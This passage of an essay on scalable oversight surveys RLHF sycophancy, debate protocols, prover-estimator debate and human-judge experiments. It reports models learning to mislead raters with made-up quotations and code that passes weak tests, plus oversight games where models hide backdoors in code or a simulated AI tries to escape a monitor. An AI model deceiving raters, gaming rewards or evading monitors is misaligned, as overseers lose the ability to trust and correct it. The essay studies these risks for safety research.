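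A model could also be honest about most things and deferential about a few. A learned habit of giving the respectable answer would be enough to earn the reward, without the model having to simulate a person, and raters do seem to encourage such habits.

### What happens in practice

Researchers call a model *sycophantic* if it agrees with people at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Mrinank Sharma and others on Anthropic's preference data. Raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, and using a model of their preferences as the reward in training sometimes made answers less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which a bias in the preference data skews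 the reward and then changes the trained model's behaviour.

That evidence fits the calculation, although most of it concerns questions that somebody could have checked. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to test directly whether RLHF teaches models to mislead their raters. The study used small models of about seven billion parameters, now well out of date, on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

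For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, which are models that score answers. One was trained on people's assessments of arguments about the stories, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a couple of simple tests of their own.

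Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether the output came from before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgements. Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives the change with the Chatbot Arena reward as a fall of 1.8 points. Approval went up all the same:

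| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, assessments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so their figures don't reflect a change in which questions it failed. After RLHF, the reading model made up more convincing quotations and statistics. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the students' tests but failed the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

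Part of this evidence hasn't held up. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut each story to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the average story has about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, between 86 and 88 per cent of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. When they reran the original training, the model ended up choosing the same option, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

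Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, let it reason step by step, and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original it had stayed around 50. They did not repeat the human study, and they tested only one of the three set-ups because they lacked computing time. They still think the underlying risk is plausible, and they accept that optimising for users' approval has misled people in real products. But they argue that the experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people.

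Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that other training pipelines also cut off long texts. They said they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because a real rater with only a few minutes can't check a long article either. The first paper mentions neither feature, so readers had good reason to think the set-up was standard practice, but the critics seem right that it wasn't.

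A rater who has never seen the story is quite a good stand-in for a mathematician judging an open conjecture, because no mathematician can look up whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. But the model couldn't look up its answer either. It mostly learned to bluff about things it didn't know, so the reading results don't show a model knowing the truth and telling the rater something else.

To test that, researchers would have to give the model the whole story and the reward model none of it, which neither team did on the reading task. Chandna and colleagues either gave both models the full story or restricted both models' access to it. In the restricted version, accuracy stayed close to chance, but training no longer raised the reward while lowering accuracy, so the original result seems to have depended on the older model or on other details of the set-up.

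The programming experiment comes closer. The model received the complete problem about two-thirds of the time, and the reward covered only the two easiest tests. The critics say in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that they would be "somewhat surprised" if the shortened problems explained most of the effect. The experiment is probably the study's best surviving evidence, although nobody has rerun it with the complete problems.

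### Correcting for what the rater believes

If raters' mistakes are predictable, an overseer might be able to correct for them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an early experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes hovered in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp on video, so people approved. Someone who knew what the raters thought they were seeing could interpret their approval as support for grasping and train the hand to grasp.

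Their theory describes behaviour by its features, such as whether a proof is correct. The true value of a piece of behaviour is a weighted sum of how strongly each feature is present, where the weights are how much the rater cares about each one. The rater's mark is the same sum, but with how strongly the rater *believes* each feature to be present. If the overseer knows those beliefs, they can treat the marks as linear equations and solve for how much the rater cares about each feature.

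Sometimes the equations have more than one solution. Suppose a rater cares about whether a proof is correct and whether it is polished, but can't follow long proofs and assumes that polished ones are correct. The rater gives polished proofs 10 marks and scruffy ones 0. The overseer can deduce only that correctness and polish are worth 10 marks together. A polished proof with a hidden flaw might deserve 0 marks, if all 10 are for correctness, or 10, if they are all for polish. Lang and Forré call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*, which consists of all the differences in true value that would leave all the rater's marks unchanged.

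More varied examples can remove this ambiguity. Suppose the overseer shows the rater a short, polished proof with a mistake that the rater can see, and the rater gives it 2 marks. Polish must then be worth 2 and correctness 8, so the long flawed proof deserves 2 marks rather than 10. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible behaviour are weighted sums of the features the rater believes the examples have. The rater can misjudge some proofs, but must judge enough different ones to show how much polish and correctness are each worth.

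In practice, nobody has a full list of the features a rater uses, let alone of the rater's beliefs about them. Lang and Forré therefore make what they call a preliminary proposal to mimic the rater's beliefs using the internal representations of a large AI model. The model's features needn't match the rater's exactly, as long as a linear translation connects them in a way that fits those beliefs. Their work is theoretical and they leave the experiments to others.

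Even a perfect model of the rater's beliefs would not be enough to correct the rater's marks on open conjectures. The calculation that lowers the long proof's mark from 10 to 2 uses the fact that the proof is flawed, and the theory assumes that the true features of the behaviour are available. If the overseer has to get those features from the AI model's internal representations, the overseer again faces the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In the example of the rater who is 95 per cent confident, an overseer who knew about that confidence could work out that the rater wants to give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but for Goldbach's conjecture the overseer would still need to find out which answer is correct.

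## Can a debate between models make a claim checkable?

An overseer who cannot judge a whole answer may be able to judge parts of it. Two proposals from 2018 rely on this. In *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of a model answer those, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly and helps with harder questions. In *recursive reward modelling*, people first train models on tasks they can judge, then use those models to help them judge harder ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes both as ways to break a hard evaluation into simpler ones that people can supervise and recombine.

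Small errors add up when a person combines many answers. If a conclusion depends on a hundred answers, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37 per cent. Some questions are also hard to split into easier parts. Goldbach's conjecture can be split into a claim about even numbers below some limit, which a computer can check, and a claim about all the larger ones, which is as hard as the original. Helfgott's proof of the weak Goldbach conjecture used this kind of split, but only because he had found an argument for the large numbers.

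### One path through the argument

Debate also divides a question into parts, but the judge has to examine only one. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two models each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which model gave more true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, but neither model has to defend a falsehood, because both may give the same answer.

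Counting primes shows how a debate can save the judge work. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose one model, the defender, claims that there are 78,499. The defender must then give separate counts for the primes below and above 500,000, and the two counts must add up to 78,499. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of the defender's is wrong. The other model, the challenger, picks a half with a wrong count, the defender splits that half in the same way, and so on. After 20 splits, only a single number is in dispute, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

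The full justification for the right answer is a tree with a million tests at the ends of its branches. The judge sees one path through the tree, with 20 additions and one test. The judge can rely on this path because the challenger has steered it towards the defender's mistake. For primes below 10¹⁰⁰, the path would have 333 splits.

Irving and colleagues stated the general result in the language of complexity theory. Their judge is a computer program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. What such a judge can settle depends on how much the models are allowed to say:

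| What the judge hears | Questions the judge can settle | Name of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Those it can answer alone | P |
| One model's answer | Those where a "yes" has a certificate it can check | NP |
| A proposal and one reply | "Is there a proposal to which no reply is good enough?" | Σ₂P |
| A debate whose length can grow with the question | Those that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | PSPACE |

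With optimal play, debate therefore expands what the judge can check from problems in NP to problems in PSPACE. Counting primes is in PSPACE because a computer can go through the numbers one at a time and store only the running total. Nobody has proved that PSPACE contains more than NP, but nearly all computer scientists think it does.

The theorem would carry over to people and trained models only under some demanding assumptions:

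- The debaters play almost perfectly. The theorem allows them unlimited computing power, and training might not even settle down. Irving and colleagues worried that two models could become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to one that started lying again.
- It is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They called this their central claim and said that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical matter.
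- The judge gets the last step right. People tend to accept a bad argument if they already believe its conclusion.
- The debate ends while the judge can still follow it, and at a point where another statement would not reverse the verdict.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate also needs two equally able models, at least one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. Two copies of one model would be equally able, but they would probably share blind spots, so both could miss the same mistake and neither would point it out.

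### Goldbach's conjecture as a game

In a debate about Goldbach's conjecture, the challenger could name an even number above 2 and the defender could answer with two primes. The judge checks that both are prime and add up to the challenger's number. If the challenger names 98, the defender replies with 19 and 79 and wins.

When the challenger's number is limited to 100 digits, the theorem covers this two-move debate. If every even number in that range is the sum of two primes, a perfect defender can always reply with two primes that add up to the challenger's number. If there is an exception, a perfect challenger names it and the defender has no valid reply. The judge doesn't need a separate proof that the number is an exception, because a perfect defender's failure shows that it is.

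With real players, such a failure would be strong evidence rather than proof. By Hardy and Littlewood's estimate, a defender who keeps subtracting random primes from a hundred-digit even number should usually get a second prime within a few hundred tries, so a million tries without success would be very surprising.

Now suppose that exactly one even number with 100 digits is an exception, and that neither model has any way to find it. There are 4.5 × 10⁹⁹ candidates, so a guess would almost certainly miss. The challenger names an ordinary number, the defender names two primes that add up to it, and the defender wins even though the conjecture is false. The judge would have seen the same debate if the conjecture were true. Debate can bring out what the debaters are able to find, but that may not be enough to determine whether a claim is true.

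The defender's wins are still slightly better evidence than the same number of cases checked in order, because a challenger playing to win will choose the numbers that seem most likely to fail. Choosing cases this way partly addresses Baker's complaint about biased samples.

A debater may also know something it cannot use under the rules. Haselgrove disproved Pólya's conjecture without finding a counterexample, so he would have lost a debate that required him to name one. He could have presented his proof in a debate conducted in words, but the judge would then have had to follow it.

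Irving and colleagues imagined a judge faced with a proof thousands of pages long in unfamiliar mathematics. The challenger says that a particular lemma is the first mistake. The defender replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and they continue until they disagree about one small inference. The judge may then be able to check the logic without knowing what the words mean, just as anyone can see that if every blorp is green and this is a blorp, then this is green. If the challenger loses the point, it can't object to an earlier line instead, because it said that the lemma was the *first* mistake. How well people judge in practice is an empirical question, and Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy.

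The right outcome of a debate about an open conjecture may be that neither model can settle it. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a model for admitting ignorance if it could defend the admission. If a model said it couldn't tell whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, an opponent that disagreed would have to produce a proof or a counterexample. An opponent whose internal state tracked the truth of conjectures might have neither. The admission of ignorance would then win the debate, and the opponent's latent knowledge would stay hidden.

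### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, the challenger always knows which half is wrong, but a real challenger may not. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They had fixed several problems with the rules, but found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no fix for these *obfuscated arguments*, which they thought might limit both debate and iterated amplification.

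Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A challenger who can only guess will find the flaw once in 1,000 debates, and the dishonest defender will win the other 999. It doesn't help to divide the argument into ten parts, each part into ten smaller ones, and each of those into ten steps, because the challenger then has to guess right three times in a row, and the chance of that is still 1 in 1,000. Training models on the results would teach them to produce more arguments with flaws that are hard to find.

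The difficulty arises when the steps are themselves hard to check, since a model could read through a thousand easy ones. For example, the smaller factor of 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, the number discussed earlier, is 193,707,721. A dishonest defender could claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and assert that none contains a factor. The Miller–Rabin test would quickly show both models that the claim is false, but to win the debate the challenger has to pick the range that contains a factor.

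A computer can factor a number of this size easily. If the defender had multiplied two secret 300-digit primes instead, no known method would find them in a reasonable time, and the challenger would be reduced to guessing. (In this case the judge could run the Miller–Rabin test too. The example is a simple stand-in for arguments where the challenger has good reasons to reject the conclusion but no short test to offer the judge.)

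If the judge let the challenger win by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, a dishonest challenger could defeat any long, correct proof. An open conjecture makes the challenger's task even harder. The challenger knows that the 21-digit number isn't prime, but it has no such reason to reject the conclusion of an alleged proof of Goldbach's conjecture, so it may not know that there is a flaw to look for.

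### Writing the whole argument out

The first major reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), requires the defender to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. The challenger names a step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The method is called *doubly-efficient debate* because both the honest debater and the judge can work efficiently.

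In the basic version of the theorem, the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. The honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and needs little more work than checking the argument from start to finish.

This stops the trick with prime factors. To defend the claim that the 21-digit number is prime, the dishonest model would have to write one line for every prime up to the number's square root, which is more than 500 million lines. The challenger could do the divisions, find the false line about 193,707,721, and show it to the judge. For the product of two 300-digit primes, the dishonest model would need more than 10²⁹⁰ lines, so it couldn't write out the argument and would lose.

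If a model had a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, this kind of debate could be very useful. Even if the proof were as long as the Riemann proof, with its 17 million lines, a person would need to look at only the one line in dispute. But the judge relies on the challenger to have read the rest competently. The models also need an argument they can write out, and a model with only a strong feeling that the conjecture is true doesn't have one.

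Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful model might do calculations that have no human-readable version of manageable length. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same point about arguments that one model can explain briefly to another but that are far too long for even a model to write out for people. In that case, the debaters would have to go back to dividing the argument into hard pieces, and obfuscation would become possible again.

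Doubly-efficient debate also requires more human judgements if those judgements are noisy. Their number then grows with the square of K, which measures how far the conclusion's probability can shift when the judge's answers shift a little. If 1,000 steps must all be right, K is about 1,000, so the judge would need to make around a million judgements before constant factors, far more than reading every step would take. A judge who is almost never wrong about small mathematical steps can use the basic version, but the noisy case shows how easily small errors can undermine a long chain of reasoning.

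### Putting odds on each part

A second reply lets the debaters use hard steps again, but no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two models different jobs. The prover argues for an answer, and the estimator says how likely each part of the argument is to be true. A debate goes like this:

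1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the original claim is true.
2. The prover divides the claim into a few parts. The estimator gives probabilities for those parts, including how they depend on one another.
3. The prover chooses a part and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They divide that part in turn, and continue until a person can judge what is left.

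At each stage, the prover gains reward if it correctly identified whether the estimator's earlier probability was too high or too low, and loses reward if it was wrong. The amount is proportional to the gap between that earlier probability and the one implied by the estimator's new probabilities. In the last round, the human's judgement replaces the new probabilities. Later rounds count for more, so an estimator that misreports its probabilities early on and then switches to the truth loses more than it gained.

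Suppose an argument has ten parts and exactly one is false, but neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover claims that 90 per cent is too low for some part and a person then judges that part, the prover gains 0.1 if the part is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so obfuscation no longer helps the prover, even though the estimator can't locate the flaw.

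Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can secure a certain average reward in this set-up, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for any prover there is an estimator, needing only moderately more computing, that limits the prover to a lower average reward if the prover is less accurate. If the prover answers 90 per cent of the questions correctly, its average reward against this estimator is at most about 90 per cent of what the honest prover could secure.

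The guarantee applies to averages over many questions, so the verdict on any particular one, such as Goldbach's conjecture, could still be wrong. It also establishes only that a good estimator exists. The proof builds one by a procedure that nobody could run, because it requires the true answers, so a real debate would need an estimator produced by training. "Moderately more" is also generous, because the bound on the estimator's size contains a factor of 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of parts at each stage. With ten parts, that factor is about a billion.

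A suitable argument must also be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts lead to only small doubts about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of its authors found and corrected the mistake, and the revised version is from July 2026.

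Evidence about a drug can be stable. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that the drug works. The majority disappears only if at least two of those eight are wrong. If two chosen at random are wrong, each of the eight has a one in four chance of being wrong, and the majority is certain to disappear. The doubt about the conclusion is then four times the doubt about each study, so ρ is 4. It would still be 4 with 1,200 studies in the same proportions.

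A proof is about as unstable as an argument can be. If one of 1,000 necessary steps is wrong and nobody knows which, each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the wrong one, but the proof has certainly failed, so ρ is 1,000. Splitting the proof into ten parts at each of three stages gives ρ = 10 per stage. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of stages, so this proof would need about 1,000, no better than letting the challenger guess. A more stable argument, with 12 parts and ρ = 4 at each of three stages, would need about 64 debates, compared with 1,728 if the challenger guessed.

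Several independent proofs of the same result would help only with the top-level claim in the debate. The Exponential Time Hypothesis now has more than one apparent refutation, and the claim that at least one of them is correct is very stable. But the theorem requires stability at every stage the debate might reach, and every necessary step within each proof still has to hold.

The checked cases, the random model, and the proof that exceptions are rare all support Goldbach's conjecture, and as with the drug studies, losing one would leave the others. But most of the confidence comes from the random model, which could fail if there is further dependence among large primes, as it failed for odd numbers. The theorem also requires a prover that can answer every part correctly, and nobody can yet answer the part about dependence.

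The procedure tends to reject unstable arguments. It may therefore reject a correct proof, but the estimator can still defend against a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might instead have to prove mathematical claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate only for evidence that is naturally uncertain.

### Questioning a single model

A second model may not always be necessary. A theorem Adi Shamir published in 1992 shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any question in PSPACE by replying to questions that the checker chooses partly at random. In principle, one model could prove its count of the primes below 10¹⁰⁰ this way, if it could do the enormous calculation.

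The method rewrites the calculation as algebra, but a step such as "ask a person whether this paragraph is misleading" can't be written that way. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover method can efficiently check every calculation with such steps. If the result depends on every human answer being right, the checker has to check every answer.

They found methods for two special cases. In the first, the human answers, or the entries in a database, follow a simple algebraic pattern. In the second, the result would stay the same even if a small share of the human answers changed. If the result could survive changes to 1 per cent of the answers, the checker would need only about a hundred of them, give or take a constant factor, however many the full calculation used. Asking several people the same question and taking a majority vote can provide this tolerance, but a chain of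 1,000 human judgements that must all be right has none.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) puts a person in the checker's role. The person repeatedly asks the model for details and checks them, accepts the claim after enough successful checks, and rejects it after one failure. The paper's guarantee applies if the claim is definitely true or false and doesn't change during the conversation. Each check must also have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says, and there must be a known limit on how often the person makes a mistake. The checks must also fit within the person's time and attention.

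The evidence starts at 1. If a false claim would pass a check with probability at most p, a successful check multiplies the evidence by 1/p. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5 per cent, the person waits until the evidence reaches 20. One well-known test catches a wrong answer to a matrix multiplication at least half the time, so five successful checks are enough, since 2⁵ is 32. (This assumes that the person makes no mistakes. Allowing for them makes each check count for less.)

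If only one item in a list of 1,000 may be wrong, each random check multiplies the evidence by 1/0.999. Raising the evidence to 20 takes 2,995 checks, nearly three times as many as checking every item once. Long reviews also give the person more chances to mistakenly reject a true claim. So far Zhang and colleagues have tried the procedure only with a second language model in the person's role.

Mathematicians can make checking a formal proof more like the matrix test. The PCP theorem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues also mention, shows that anyone with a formal proof can rewrite it so that a flaw appears throughout the new version. A checker that reads three randomly chosen bits then has a fixed chance of noticing the flaw. But this works only if every step is formal, and in that case a computer could usually check the original proof from beginning to end.

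Without a proof, the person could ask the model to split randomly chosen even numbers into pairs of primes. Under Zhang and colleagues' rules, this would count as evidence only if each check had a known chance, above zero, of failing if Goldbach's conjecture were false. Nobody can give such a figure, since there might be only one exception among infinitely many even numbers. Each success therefore multiplies the evidence by 1, which leaves it unchanged however many checks the model passes.

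## How well have weaker judges done against stronger models?

Debate helps an overseer only if judges tend to reach the right verdict, and only experiments can show whether they do. In these experiments, the judge must be unable to answer the question alone, but the researchers must know the answer to check the verdict. Researchers usually either choose judges who know less than an expert would, or give the debaters a text that the judge can't see.

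### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed the first approach in 2021 and called it *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who use it and that of experts. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with ten hired participants and a 52-billion-parameter model. Five people answered exam questions in many subjects, and five answered questions about 5,000-word stories with a five-minute limit. Each person answered 100 multiple-choice questions while chatting with the model and another 100 alone.

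| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, plain prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored higher than either the model or people alone, but these figures exclude the best participant in each group. Those two scored 84 and 89 per cent without help, so the model had no advantage over them. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which an overseer of an open conjecture would not have. When the weighted vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, it was right only 81 per cent of the time.

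Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts to learn why the teams had done well. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average against 5.6), and those who sent none did best. If cross-examining the model had produced the gains, the opposite pattern would have been more likely. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

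A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Participants alone got about 57 per cent right, which is what someone would score by knowing 43 per cent of the answers and guessing the rest from four options. If that person copied the model instead of guessing, and the model was right on 57 per cent of those questions too, they would score almost 76 per cent. The actual score was 75.4. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72 per cent, and the actual score was 76.8. Using the model's best scores raises the two estimates to 80 and 77 per cent, so the calculation can't establish what people did. But they could have scored about this well without judging any of the model's arguments.

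Recchia and colleagues found no link between messages and accuracy on the stories, where participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. So the reading result may reflect something closer to real oversight, such as asking the model for a quotation and finding it in the text.

When a rater answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest, the team scores the same as the model alone once the model knows everything the rater knows. With an open conjecture, the rater doesn't know the answer, so they can only defer.

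### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions while chatting with GPT-3.5. They got 69 per cent right, while the model alone got 75 per cent. People who also read a short argument for each option got 73 per cent, not significantly different from the model's score.

People had much more time in the main experiment. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer, did about 20 minutes of research online and gave a final probability. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

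GPT-4 answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly. Participants' final answers were correct 74 per cent of the time without the list and 73 per cent with it. They had learned a good deal since their first guesses, but were no more accurate than if they had copied GPT-4's answers.

On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, participants' average confidence in its answer rose after they read it and again after they researched it, though they moved towards wrong answers less strongly than towards right ones. The rise may reflect *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Many participants treated a failure to find a contradiction as support. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". The list was of limited help, since experts thought that only 39 per cent of its suggestions on those questions were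 likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

An open conjecture is an especially bad case for this kind of research. Whether the model says Goldbach's conjecture is true or false, the rater will find no proof that the model is wrong.

### Hidden texts

The other way to create a gap is to hide information from the judge. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters read a story that the judge couldn't see. Judges did better after a debate than after *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges in this set-up, and helped more when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

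Part of debate's benefit may be that debaters find the relevant passages for the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weak models as judges on mathematics, coding and logic, mostly on tasks where the judge could see the same information as the debaters. They found that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

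Kenton's version is closer to reading a proof, where the whole argument is on the page and the difficulty is following it.

Results also depend on which form of consultancy a method is compared with. Researchers often tell the adviser which answer to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one, so a judge who always trusts the adviser is right only half the time. Real models usually give the answer they consider best. In *open consultancy* the adviser also chooses its answer, which makes this form much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the adviser.

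### Measuring the gap in Elo points

None of these experiments says how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure that with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. A player who is d points behind an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

Equal players expect 50 per cent each. A player 200 points behind expects 24 per cent, and one 400 points behind expects 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

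Engels and colleagues took each model's general rating from users' votes on Chatbot Arena. For each game, they also rated the model separately as the overseer and as the model trying to escape oversight. They then fitted a line with up to three sections to relate each game rating to the general rating. Below a certain general rating, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above that, its game rating rises in a straight line, then levels off because there is nothing more to learn.

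They first tried this on a simple game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win. Once a model has found this strategy, being more intelligent doesn't help it play better.

The four main games were closer to oversight:

- In *Mafia*, five villagers try to identify one hidden opponent by discussion and voting.
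- In *debate*, the judge plays the overseer, and the main test used questions that invite common misconceptions.
- In *backdoor code*, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects it.
- In *wargames*, a simulated AI system tries to escape from a company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens.

In debate, better judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at beating them. With backdoored code, attackers gained more from general ability than inspectors did, because more capable attackers were more likely to write backdoors that worked, though no better at hiding them.

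Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to study *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and so on. It works only if every step succeeds. Suppose a game gives the overseer a 700-point advantage over an equally capable model, each general point is worth one point in the game, and the target model is 1,000 general points ahead of the trusted one. In a single step, the overseer is 300 points behind and succeeds 15 per cent of the time. With five steps of 200 points, each overseer is 500 points ahead and succeeds almost 95 per cent of the time, so all five succeed about 76 per cent of the time. If the game favours the other side, adding steps makes success less likely.

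For a target 400 general points ahead of the first overseer, with the best number of steps, they estimated these success rates:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is far higher than the others but barely better than chance at this gap, because a judge who tosses a coin gets 50 per cent in debate and almost nothing in the other games. Nobody ran the nested procedure. The figures are extrapolated from the fitted lines, assuming that no game levels off and that each step is independent of the others. I would put more weight on the general pattern, that success falls as the gap grows and that the rate depends heavily on the game, than on any of the four percentages.

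### When a critic helps

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 logic puzzles, which require working out a rule from a few example grids. In each pair, the stronger model proposed a solution, a second copy of that model acted as critic and said whether it agreed, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They compared this with open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic. The judge could see the whole problem in both cases.

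The last column below shows how much the judge's score changed when the researchers added a critic. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Task | Stronger model and share it solves alone | Judge and share it solves alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 74% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65% | +14.0 points |
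| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, 65% | Qwen3-4B, 52% | −0.2 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 68% | gpt-oss-20B, 59% | +1.4 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 63% | Gemini 3 Flash, 13% | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, 61% | Opus 4.5, 29% | +15.7 points |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and that is probably the safer figure. The two small changes were not significant. In the three pairs that improved, the judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected hardly any more of the right ones. Approving fewer wrong solutions is the more useful improvement for training, because approval rewards the model for its mistake.

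In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither condition held in the two failures, so the experiment can't show which matters more, and Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The gpt-oss judge largely stopped doing its own checks when a critic joined the debate. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the share it had checked for itself fell from 67–82 per cent to 16–31 per cent.

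Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the gain from the critic's first statement. Replacing the critic with a second independent adviser did not close the gap on the programming problems. Where debate helped, the judges ended up about as accurate as the critic. This suggests that the critic's accuracy limits theirs, since a judge who depends on the critic's findings will usually miss what the critic misses.

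Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but it made good use of a critic because the critic often pointed to something Flash could check, such as a grid that didn't fit the proposed rule. In the programming problems, the critic could offer an input on which the program failed. Certificates like these could work equally well for a wrong step in a proof.

### Letting the models reach agreement

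If weak judges struggle to follow a dispute, the models could try to settle it themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues had two AI advisers look for the point their disagreement depended on, the *crux*, and let them change their answers. They tested this on 620 expert-level science and general knowledge questions where the advisers had started with different answers and exactly one was right.

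| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate advisers, no discussion | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better adviser alone | 64.6% |

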